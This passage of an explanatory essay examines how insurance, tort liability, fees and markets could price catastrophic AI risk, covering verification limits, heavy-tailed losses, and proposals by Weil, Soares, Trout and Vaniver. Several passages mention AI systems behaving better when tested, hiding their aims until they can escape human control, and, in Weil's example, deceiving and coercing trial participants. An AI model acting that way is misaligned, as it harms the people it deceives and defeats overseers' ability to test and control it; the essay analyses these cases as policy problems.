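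*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result but draws a more hopeful conclusion. No verifier can tell whether an arbitrary AI model will always produce acceptable output. But common neural networks do a fixed amount of computation and stop, so a verifier could in principle try every possible input. In practice there are far too many. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values.

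Melo and colleagues therefore suggest putting a filter after the model. A "judge function" checks each output, and the system replaces any unacceptable output with a safe one. The owner of the payment agent, for example, could block any payment that would take the day's total above $50,000. If the filter worked and the agent had no other way to move money, it could pay out at most $50,000 a day, so an insurer would know the maximum daily loss without understanding the model.

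A filter for "helps to cause a catastrophe" would be much harder to write, because the harm may depend on what people do with the output months later. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge function is the main practical difficulty.

They also recommend building AI systems from components whose properties engineers have already proved. Alfonseca and colleagues are more pessimistic. They note that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as train-scheduling software, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would have to be too general for such methods. Neither proof shows how useful a system built from verified components could be.

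### Why an undecidable question can still have a probability

An insurer can estimate a probability despite the undecidability proofs. Suppose 10,000 similar businesses use software that nobody can fully analyse, and it crashes at 200 of them in a year. An insurer can estimate a similar business's chance of a crash next year at about 2%, without an algorithm that identifies which businesses will have one.

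Insurance policies also cover a limited period. Whether a program will ever stop is undecidable in general, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for that long.

A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify them for every size. When the paper appeared in 2016, about 40 programs in the five-state class were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the whole class and proved that a program discovered in 1989 holds the record.

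The proofs do rule out a tool that can take any AI system and correctly report whether it is safe. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can recognise superintelligence in every case, so a law or bond that applied to "superintelligent systems" would need a narrower, measurable definition. Insurers have to rely on evidence about particular systems, and for catastrophic failures that evidence is very hard to collect.

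### How much a clean record shows

If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the source of the earlier figure of 3 million clean tests for a one-in-a-million failure rate.

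A failure rate of one in a million tasks may be far too high if each failure is a catastrophe. At that rate, a system used as often as the payment agent, which does 2 million tasks a year, would cause about two catastrophes a year. To show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below 1%, the developer would need about 600 million clean runs, equivalent to 300 years of use. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take the equivalent of 3,000 years of use.

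The developer could run 300 copies for one year instead. But if every copy uses the same model in the same year, they might all miss the conditions that would cause the failure. The runs would then be much less informative than 300 separate years.

The count may also have to start again if the developer changes the model, gives it a new tool or sells it to a new kind of customer. If a system can recognise a test and behave better during it, more tests of the same kind won't help. Testers also can't let a catastrophe happen, so they have to isolate the system from the world, which makes tests for catastrophic harm less realistic.

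An insurer can still get a number by combining the record with a starting assumption. Suppose there have been ten years without a catastrophe:

| Starting assumption | Estimate after ten clean years | Expected yearly loss for a $10 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| As if the insurer had already seen 2 years, 1 with a catastrophe | 1 in 12 | $833 million |
| As if the insurer had already seen 100 years, 1 with a catastrophe | 1 in 110 | $91 million |

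Both calculations follow the rules of probability and use the same evidence, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the starting assumption.

### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible events but can't assign defensible probabilities to them. Economists now call this second case Knightian uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that frontier AI presents a worse problem, because nobody can even list all the possible events.

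Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage people's livers, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it does to a patient. There is no comparable description of the harm an AI system might do by behaving in a way nobody foresaw. Analysts also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem.

The remedy that Carpenter and colleagues propose is "dark speculation", which combines scenario writing with the work of insurance underwriters:

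1. A team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has not happened.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the story's probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have happened.
4. The organisers combine the estimates, publish the results and commission another story.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars. Underwriters can do much more with this scenario than with "AI-assisted terrorism" because it specifies a place, a time and a number of passengers. A good scenario also includes points where someone could have prevented the disaster, such as a check on who was using a laboratory, so underwriters can use it to identify precautions as well as estimate a price.

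The combined estimate is a simple sum:

Expected yearly loss = Σ (frequency × average loss) for observed catastrophes + Σ (frequency × average loss) for imagined ones

Suppose a known kind of catastrophe happens on average once every 20 years and costs $2 billion each time, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. Underwriters then consider a new scenario and give it a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. This adds $200 million a year, raising the estimate to $300 million. An analyst who relied only on history would still report $100 million. Both estimates leave out any catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

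Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show what an analyst loses by not speculating. But the model measures the analyst's error against the speculators' estimate, and no one knows whether that estimate is right. The model also assumes that underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. Errors about probability could matter even more. If the true chance in the example were 1 in 50,000, the new scenario would warrant only $2 million a year, and the analyst who ignored it would be much closer to the truth.

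A vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. Keeping the people who write the stories separate from the underwriters is meant to reduce this danger, since underwriters may find it easier to give a low probability to a story they didn't write. This seems sensible, but it can't give the underwriters data they lack.

Carpenter and colleagues discuss several other weaknesses. A team that has imagined many disasters may become overconfident that it has found most of them. Criminals could learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI system might choose a harmful action that the stories didn't include, so some stories may have to stay secret. The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, although a newly discovered software flaw could lead to a series of attacks.

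### What scenario exercises have produced so far

Dark speculation about AI is still a proposal. The closest existing exercise is part of the American terrorism insurance scheme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses. According to an AI Frontiers article that Carpenter co-wrote, the scheme has run 11 annual data collections so far, and each one since at least 2020 has used a new scenario. Insurers above a certain size have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

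In the 2026 scenario, terrorists destroy several data centres in Virginia with a hijacked cargo plane while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers have to consider property damage, disability claims and the wider economic effects, then work out how much they and the government would each pay.

These exercises estimate damage but not probability. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the losses came to more than $240 billion. If such an attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $240 million a year. At 1 in 100,000, it would be $2.4 million. An insurer would need to know which figure was closer to the truth before it could set a premium. Because the attacks are imaginary, insurers also have no real claims to check the damage estimates against.

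An AI version would be harder to run. The terrorism scenarios specify where a plane crashes or a bomb explodes, whereas a failure in a widely used AI model could set off other failures around the world. Carpenter and his co-authors accept this but think the experiment is worthwhile, partly because the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They also expect the stories to help governments prepare even if the loss estimates are poor. That is a good reason to run the exercises but a weak reason to base premiums on the results.

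### When the average loss is infinite

The model of dark speculation assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. That may seem obvious, but some common models of extreme events don't have a finite average. In the Pareto distribution, which insurers often use for large losses, the chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is:

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss included, which is $1 million in this example, and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail, so very large losses are more common. Losses above $10 million are a hundredth as common as losses above $1 million if α is 2, and a tenth as common if α is 1.

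When α is greater than 1, the average loss is α × m ÷ (α − 1). If m is $1 million, the average is $2 million when α is 2 and $11 million when α is 1.1. When α is 1, the average is infinite, because losses between $1 million and $10 million add about $2.3 million to it, and so does every tenfold range above that, without end.

A policy limit solves this problem for the insurer. If α is 1 and the limit is $1 billion, the insurer's average payment per loss is $1 million × (1 + ln 1,000), or about $7.9 million. The rest of the loss falls on the developer, if it can pay, and otherwise on the public. To put a finite figure on that remainder, the table assumes that no loss can exceed $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output.

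| Tail index | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Average loss with no ceiling | Insurer's average payment with a $1 billion limit | Average loss above the limit, with a $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | $2 million | $2.0 million | $1,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | $11 million | $6.0 million | $3.4 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | $7.9 million | $11.5 million |
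| 0.8 | 1 in 250 | Infinite | $15.9 million | $179 million |

As the index falls from 2 to 0.8, the insurer's average payment rises about eightfold, while the average loss above the limit rises 179,000-fold. A premium for the first $1 billion can therefore be fairly accurate and still give almost no idea of the total danger. A $1 billion limit is also generous, at 20 times the largest specialist AI limit.

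Nobody knows the tail index for AI losses, and it would be hard to measure even with much better records. Suppose an insurer had data on 100 large losses and estimated the index at 1.1. The 95% range would run from about 0.9 to 1.3, so the average loss could be as low as $4 million or could be infinite.

A limit makes the insurer's average loss finite, but not necessarily easy to estimate. If α is 1 and the limit is $1 billion, the insurer would need about 3,100 independent losses before the typical error in its estimate fell to 10%. With fewer losses, the estimate would depend heavily on whether the sample included one or two very large ones.

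### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that heavy tails could also undermine cost-benefit analysis. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee a little extra consumption in the future. The answer depends on how poor people might be then, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has almost nothing.

In one common model of welfare, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much as today if consumption has fallen to 1% of its current level, and a million times as much if it has fallen to 0.1%. A 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to 1% therefore adds $1 to the value of a guaranteed future dollar. A 1 in 100,000 chance of falling to 0.1% adds $10, even though it is ten times less likely. If this pattern continues without limit as outcomes get worse, the value of the guaranteed dollar is infinite.

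Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He also showed that a heavy tail can come from limited data. Even if extreme outcomes are very rare, an analyst with limited data can't be sure how rare, and allowing for that doubt gives the forecast a heavier tail than the real distribution has. More data makes extreme outcomes look less likely, but in Weitzman's model no finite amount of data makes the answer finite. Assuming a floor below which consumption can't fall does make it finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the floor is set.

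Other economists objected to the theorem. William Nordhaus argued that it holds only in the special case where the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. He also pointed out that societies do not spend unlimited amounts to avoid very small chances of catastrophe. Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has a maximum, the answer is finite even with a heavy tail. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange observed that an infinite value for the first guaranteed dollar does not mean people should pay an infinite amount, because the next dollar is worth less to a ruined society once it has received some help.

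These objections are convincing arguments against the idea that society should spend everything it has on preventing one catastrophe, and Weitzman did not want people to take the infinity literally. But the objections do little to weaken his more modest conclusion that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on uncheckable assumptions about extreme outcomes.

For insurance, the theorem matters mainly above the policy limit. An insurer that will never pay more than $1 billion doesn't have to know whether the worst case is $10 trillion or the collapse of civilisation. A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous system has to consider that difference, and the insurer's premium won't help it do so. The theorem also assumes that a future payment is certain to arrive, but no insurer could guarantee payment after a disaster that destroyed most of the economy.

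### What terrorism and satellite insurers had

Insurers can reply that they have often covered new risks with very little data. They rushed to exclude terrorism after the 2001 attacks, but terrorism cover brought in an estimated $68.3 billion in premiums from 2003 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

This shows that a market can develop, but not that its prices are right. The Congressional Research Service also reports that insurers typically provide 30% to 35% of terrorism cover without a specific charge. The United States had no attack on the scale of 11 September during those 21 years. At the 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with a yearly chance as high as 13%, so insurers could have been charging much too little or much too much without finding out.

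Terrorism insurers also had the government behind them. In 2016 the Treasury concluded that the cover available "would likely not be possible in the absence of the program" (Carrier Management, 2016). The deductibles that insurers must pay before the government contributes totaled about $63 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. Federal payments would probably start well before losses reached that figure, because a single attack is very unlikely to affect every insurer.

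Insurers therefore price the part of a terrorism loss that they keep. The losses in the nuclear scenario were more than twice the programme's $100 billion limit, and nobody has priced the excess. The programme itself expires on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

Terrorism insurers also have records of where insured buildings are, what they are worth and how many people work in them, so they can estimate the damage from a bomb of a given size even if they can't predict an attack. An insurer of a frontier AI developer has no similar record of what a misused model could damage.

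Satellite insurance began with even less experience. Insurers first covered a satellite in 1965, eight years after Sputnik, the first satellite, reached orbit. They began by covering damage before launch and later added cover for the launch and for operation in orbit. This let them start with a risk they understood and extend the cover as they learned more.

A satellite has an agreed value, which limits the claim if the satellite is lost. Launch failures are obvious almost immediately and common enough to learn from. If insurers cover 30 launches a year and 5% fail, they will see about 15 failures in ten years. That is too few for a precise estimate but enough to reveal a serious mistake in the premium. One failed launch doesn't usually cause others, although a design fault can affect several satellites of the same type.

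The satellite market comes close to meeting several of Berliner's criteria, including a limited maximum loss and a measurable frequency. An AI catastrophe could fail both, and a fault in a shared model would also cause correlated losses. Leung and colleagues place three kinds of AI risk outside conventional insurance and consider only one of them, dependence on a shared model, a new problem. The others are AI agents whose design makes them easy to exploit, which need better controls before anyone insures them, and deliberate misconduct, which insurers have long excluded.

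The satellite precedent is most useful for AI losses that are limited and survivable. An insurer could sell a hospital group $50 million of cover against AI-assisted attacks, charge too much at first, and lower the price as it learned from claims. It could not correct its price this way for a catastrophe that happened only once, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

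## Charging in advance for losses that can never be collected

An insurer could sell $1 trillion of cover against human extinction for a few dollars and still profit, because nobody would be left to make a claim. If the law required developers to buy this cover, competition between insurers would push the premium down to almost nothing, and a reckless developer would pay no more than a careful one.

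Bets on extinction have the same settlement problem. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out within ten years is worthless even to a buyer who thinks the chance is 50%, because she could never spend her winnings. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives should cost the same as a safe bond that pays $100 in ten years, since the bond also has value only if people are alive to be paid. An observer therefore couldn't estimate the chance of extinction by comparing the two prices.

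The price of the bond might reflect whether many people expect the world to end. People who expect this can profit from that belief only by spending more now, either by borrowing or by saving less. If enough people did this, interest rates would rise.

### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to forecast advanced AI. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is:

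r = ρ + m + γ × g

Here ρ is people's preference for spending now over spending later, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and the chance of extinction is zero, the interest rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. If AI instead raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save.

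Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation in 89. When they first made the argument, rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Interest rates measure extinction risk only roughly. By the formula above, a 10% chance of extinction spread over 30 years would add about 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year rate. A 1% chance would add about 0.03 points, which is less than bond yields often move in a day for unrelated reasons.

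Bond prices also can't be used to tell disaster from extreme good fortune. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss", a future in which AI ends scarcity, have the same effect on asset prices, because in both cases people stop needing their savings. The paper also finds that American government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and that the fall lasted at least 15 trading days.

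Under their model, the average release made investors expect slower growth, a smaller chance of doom or bliss, or some of both. If doom and bliss explained the whole change, each release lowered their combined yearly probability by about 0.13 percentage points. Over fifteen releases, that adds up to almost 2 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2%. That seems high, and slower expected growth or unrelated news probably explains part of the change.

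Economists disagree about whether advanced AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If he is right, low bond yields are poor evidence that investors expect no dramatic change from AI.

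Traders also have little to gain from correcting a mistaken interest rate. A trader who finds an underpriced share can buy it and profit when others notice. A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original interest-rate argument, pointed out that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. A client who knew the answer could at most spend more money sooner.

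All of these problems concern the total risk to the world. A regulator who wants to charge one developer needs to know how much of that risk the developer adds, and no interest rate shows this.

### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, also proposes charging developers after a near miss. A developer would compensate the victims for their injuries and pay them punitive damages, which go beyond their own losses and would reflect the much greater harm that the developer risked.

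In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them fall ill. The company probably shuts the system down, but it could not have been confident beforehand that the system would fail in such a limited way.

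Suppose the company should have recognised a one-in-a-million chance that the system would kill all 8 billion people on Earth. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the expected harm is:

1/1,000,000 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion

If the system has a 10% chance of causing a near miss first, damages have to be $800 billion per near miss for the developer to expect to pay $80 billion. No developer could pay that much, and the damages, which are meant to deal with uninsurable harm, would themselves be too large to insure. Weil puts the most cover a company can buy at about $10 billion, so insurance would help only slightly.

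The table shows what happens for other chances of a near miss, assuming the developer is worth $50 billion and has no insurance.

| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed per near miss | What the developer can expect to pay | Share of the $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $160 billion | $25 billion | 31% |
| 10% | $800 billion | $5 billion | 6% |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $500 million | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $50 million | 0.06% |
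| None | No award is possible | $0 | 0% |

With a 10% chance of a near miss, this developer would face the full charge only if the chance of extinction were below about 1 in 16 million. Above that level, the developer is judgment-proof, so it pays nothing extra for making the system more dangerous.

Weil describes a gamble in which a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion, and the expected harm is $80 billion. A $50 billion company that had to pay damages would still take the gamble, because it would lose only about $5 billion of its expected gain, or at most $15 billion if the new profits were also available to pay victims.

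The scheme would still give the developer a much stronger incentive to spend on safety. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, the developer's expected cost would be $10 million under ordinary liability and $5 billion with punitive damages, 500 times as much.

### What a jury would have to estimate

A jury would set the damages after hearing experts for each side. It would have to estimate only the risk the developer should have seen in this system when deploying it, not the chance that AI in general causes extinction. Even that estimate is very hard to make. If one expert says one in a million and the other says one in a billion, the damages in the example are either $800 billion or $800 million.

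Weil also includes smaller catastrophes in the calculation, but they make little difference. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people adds $1 billion to the expected harm. The chance of extinction therefore accounts for almost 99% of the total, although it is the number experts have the least evidence for.

Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate in each case. A developer deciding whether to take a risk responds to the damages it expects, so random errors should do little harm as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. This would be right if developers could pay any award. But suppose the correct award is $50 billion, and half of juries award nothing and half award $100 billion. A company worth $50 billion pays either nothing or $50 billion, so on average it pays $25 billion, half the correct award.

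The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a formula that would leave juries less discretion. A court would compare the accident with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, and damages would rise steeply with each match. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary because it gives every item equal weight, and because some items, such as whether a system improves itself, don't have a yes-or-no answer. He would welcome a better formula if its inputs were easier to estimate than those in his own.

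Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making catastrophe less likely. If a filter stopped 90% of near misses but did nothing about the extinction risk, and juries kept awarding $800 billion, expected damages would fall from $80 billion to $8 billion while expected harm stayed at $80 billion. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes awarding the largest damages where preventing the small harm would also tend to prevent the large one. That would weaken the reward for the filter, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody can observe.

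American law is a further obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. If the people injured in the clinical trial lost $100 million, punitive damages of $800 billion would be 8,000 times their loss. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to make the necessary changes. Two prominent scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts have not adopted the idea. A state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional question would remain.

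### A catastrophe with no warning

A court can act on a near miss, but the most dangerous system might never cause one. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. That system's developer would be in the bottom row of the table and pay nothing.

Weil concedes that his scheme would work poorly if the people running AI companies expected such warnings to be rare. But he argues that the warnings don't have to happen, because expecting to be sued is enough to make developers take care. A developer also can't be sure that its system will fail without warning, since a slightly different version might attempt a takeover too early and get caught.

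This answer works well for systems that are clumsy or interested only in their immediate task, like the one running the clinical trial, but much less well for a system that hides its aims effectively. A developer that made its system better at hiding its aims, even by accident, would reduce its own expected damages. Weil says other policies would have to deal with catastrophes of this kind.

### Paying people before risking their lives

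Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, suggests making developers pay before anything goes wrong. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), he argues that a company that risks people's lives without being able to compensate them is in effect stealing from them, so it should buy their permission. In the post's example, a one-in-a-million risk to a life valued at $10 million costs $10, so the developer would pay everyone on Earth $10.

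The total is again $80 billion. A developer that can't afford it can still deploy the system under Weil's rule and go bankrupt if a court later awards damages, but under Soares's rule it has to raise the money first or abandon the project. The payment under Soares's rule also doesn't depend on a near miss, so the developer of a system that hides its aims would have to pay too.

At higher risks, the charge would effectively be a ban. A 1% chance of extinction would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total, about eight times the world's yearly economic output. Soares would probably not mind, since he wants governments to stop the development of advanced AI until researchers know how to make it safe. He offers the payment as a principle and doesn't expect anyone to adopt it as policy.

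Soares leaves open who would set the price. He suggests that society could estimate the risk from large prediction markets, but a bet on extinction has the settlement problem described above. Asking people what they would accept doesn't work either. Some would take $10 for a one-in-a-million risk, others would want $1,000, and a few would refuse any sum. If everyone has to agree, one person can stop the project. Otherwise, someone has to decide what price is fair for those who refuse, and they are forced to accept it.

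Soares would also let developers borrow against their future success, which could undo the main advantage of his plan. People paid with promises of a share in a developer's future profits would receive something only if the gamble succeeded. The developer would also have little reason to be cautious about making these promises, because it would never have to keep them after a catastrophe.

### A fee based on a survey of experts

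In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the state collect the money. Every developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. In return, the government would take on the developer's liability for losses that private insurers can't cover. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely those disasters are.

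Trout includes the developers among the experts because they know the most about their own systems. To encourage honest answers, he relies on a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. The main part of the score for an answer is:

Score = ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

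Suppose the survey asks whether a training run has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster. The experts predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Those who said yes score ln(40 ÷ 25), or about 0.47. Those who said no score ln(60 ÷ 75), or about −0.22. Experts with higher scores get more money. (The full method also rewards accurate predictions and uses a geometric average.)

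The method favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes usually expects more yes answers than an expert who believes it is no. She therefore expects yes to be more common than the group predicts, so her best strategy is to answer yes. This works only if she thinks most of the others will also answer honestly.

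This solves part of the settlement problem, since the organisers can pay the experts as soon as the survey closes, without waiting for a disaster. But the score rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy. If they have all read the same mistaken research, their honest answers can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the scores would not reveal the error.

Developers would still have a reason to lie. Suppose the fee is $80 billion, and one developer's answer has a 1% weight in the average. It could cut its fee by $800 million by claiming the risk is zero, so the reward for honesty would have to exceed that amount. Trout proposes instead to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Its answer would then affect only its competitors' fees, so it might exaggerate the danger to make them pay more.

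Trout therefore wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents, with heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from surveying experts just before the official survey, because the method needs people to predict the answers from their own knowledge. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fee might also give developers little reason to improve a particular system. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. But in his own sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI "trained on compute x". If the survey included no other questions, a developer could lower its fee only by training a smaller model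 or persuading the experts that all models of that size had become safer.

Trout would make the second option easier by spending the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions under a rule called quadratic financing:

Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one developer's contribution. If five developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $25 million, including $20 million from the government. If only one developer contributes and gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. The rule directs public money to research that many developers find useful, but it also rewards a developer for splitting its contribution among false identities.

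Trout thinks the fee would give developers a clearer signal than Weil's punitive damages. He argues that courts would estimate the link between a near miss and a catastrophe inconsistently, and that a developer might decide good lawyers are a better investment than safety. A fee due before training is harder to avoid. But the developer gets no real indemnity for extinction in return, because the government could not pay after such a disaster either. Trout says the programme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others.

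### Betting against the cheapest insurer

*Secondary Risk Markets*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong user Vaniver, proposes getting the price from a market instead. In ordinary insurance, a customer usually buys from the insurer that charges the least, which may be the one that most underestimates the risk. Other insurers who see the mistake can't make money by correcting it.

In the post's example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance she will break it, and Carol thinks there is a 9% chance. Alice pays Bob $51 to guarantee the $1,000. Carol would have charged at least $90, but her estimate doesn't affect what Alice pays.

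Vaniver would let Carol bet against Bob:

1. A regulator estimates the possible damage, which is $1,000 here.
2. Bob deposits twice that amount. Half of it is set aside for the camera's owner.
3. Bob offers the other half for sale as "synthetic risk", which pays the buyer if the camera breaks. He has to offer $10 of it at each percentage point of probability, from 0% to 100%.
4. Anyone else can deposit money and sell more synthetic risk at any price.

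Bob buys the lots priced below 5%. Carol buys the four lots between 5% and 9%, which cost her $2.80 and pay $40 if the camera breaks. She values them at $3.60 (9% of $40), while Bob expects them to cost him $2 (5% of $40), so each expects to gain 80 cents. Further trading should move the market price to around 7%. If Bob's contract with Alice follows the market, she pays $70 instead of $51. She would then borrow the camera if that was worth $80 to her, but not if it was worth $60.

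Over many such bets, money moves from people who estimate risk badly to people who estimate it well. But the design has several weaknesses, some of which Vaniver admits. Bob could buy all the synthetic risk himself, which would bring back the ordinary insurance market. Carol gains $40 if the camera breaks, so she has a small reason to break it. The scheme also ties up twice as much capital, and insurers are already short of capital for large AI losses.

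The scheme fails completely for extinction. The deposit for 8 billion lives at $10 million each would be $160 quadrillion, and even a much smaller deposit would not produce a useful price. Carol would never collect on a bet that everyone dies, so she would not pay $2.80 for it, and only the optimists would be left in the market. Vaniver reaches the same conclusion and falls back on ordinary liability and insurance, where people can bet on questions that will be answered fairly soon.

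Another forum post, *Risk Contracts*, suggests tradeable permits for global risks, modelled on those for carbon emissions. The government would limit the total risk, and trading would determine who could take it. Permits avoid the settlement problem because buyers pay at the start. But somebody still has to decide how many permits each AI project needs, and companies would bid according to how much they expected to earn, not how safe they were.

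### A tax whose rate is a judgment

All the schemes that could charge for extinction risk work like a tax or a licence fee. Soares and Trout would charge the developer before it takes the risk, and Weil would charge it after a near miss. The rate would depend on the judgment of a jury, a government agency or a panel of experts. In an ordinary insurance market, an insurer that gets the probability wrong eventually loses money, but nobody in these schemes would lose money for underestimating the chance of extinction.

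Weil supports Pigouvian taxes in general and used to campaign for a carbon tax. He considers them less suitable for AI because AI risk has no unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever emits it. Two models of the same size can pose very different risks, and he thinks a court would know more about the difference after an accident than a tax authority would before one. That is a real advantage of waiting, but waiting also means collecting nothing from a developer whose system gives no warning.

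Defenders of these schemes reply that developers currently pay nothing for the risk of extinction, which would be right only if there were no risk. Weil says that courts could apply his idea in a "rough and ready way" now and refine it later. He adds that writing ordinary safety rules takes even more knowledge, since a regulator has to know what developers should do about the risk as well as how large it is. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view that liability should merely fill the gaps until such rules exist.

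The arithmetic gives this reply some support. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the one-in-a-million risk, preventing $40 billion of expected harm. A developer that pays no charge has no financial reason to buy it. If the charge is $8 billion, a tenth of the correct amount, halving the risk saves the developer $4 billion, so it buys the safeguard. The charge could be almost 40 times too low and still lead to the right decision.

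An advance charge, like an insurance premium, works only if it falls when the developer buys a safeguard. The people setting the rate can therefore get the total charge wrong by a large factor and still do some good, provided they can tell which of two systems is safer. But a charge that is far too high could stop a project whose benefits are greater than its risks.

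## Testing whether pricing harm avoids the alignment question

The people who set such a charge have to tell which of two AI systems is safer, but they may not have to agree on what either system should value. Motor insurers don't need that kind of agreement to cover patient drivers, selfish ones, and people who disagree about whether cities should allow cars at all. They need to know only how often drivers like these crash and how much the crashes cost.

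Insurers can ignore values because legislatures and courts decide, one statute or case at a time, which injuries deserve compensation. An insurer can therefore cover both a religious hospital and a fertility clinic without deciding which is right about embryos, and change its premiums if the law changes.

A price also lets people with different values act on the same figure. Suppose two bank directors must choose an AI system to handle customers' accounts. One thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated, and the other would rather not use AI at all. If insurance costs $900,000 a year with one system and $300,000 with the other, both have a reason to prefer the second. Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that market mechanisms bring their own enforcement because they direct capital. Writing a list of correct values for AI and persuading a whole country to accept it would take much longer than pricing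 its harms, if anyone could do it.

### Values inside the law of damages

The premium still depends on value judgments built into the law of damages. American regulators value any life at about $10 million, but courts usually base compensation for a death partly on the income the victim would have earned. Suppose one company's delivery robots kill one working surgeon a year and a rival's kill one retired person. If the awards are $8 million and $500,000, the first company's robots cost 16 times as much to insure. The insurer doesn't have to believe that a surgeon's life is worth 16 times as much, but a developer could still lower its premium by sending its robots past retirement homes instead of hospitals.

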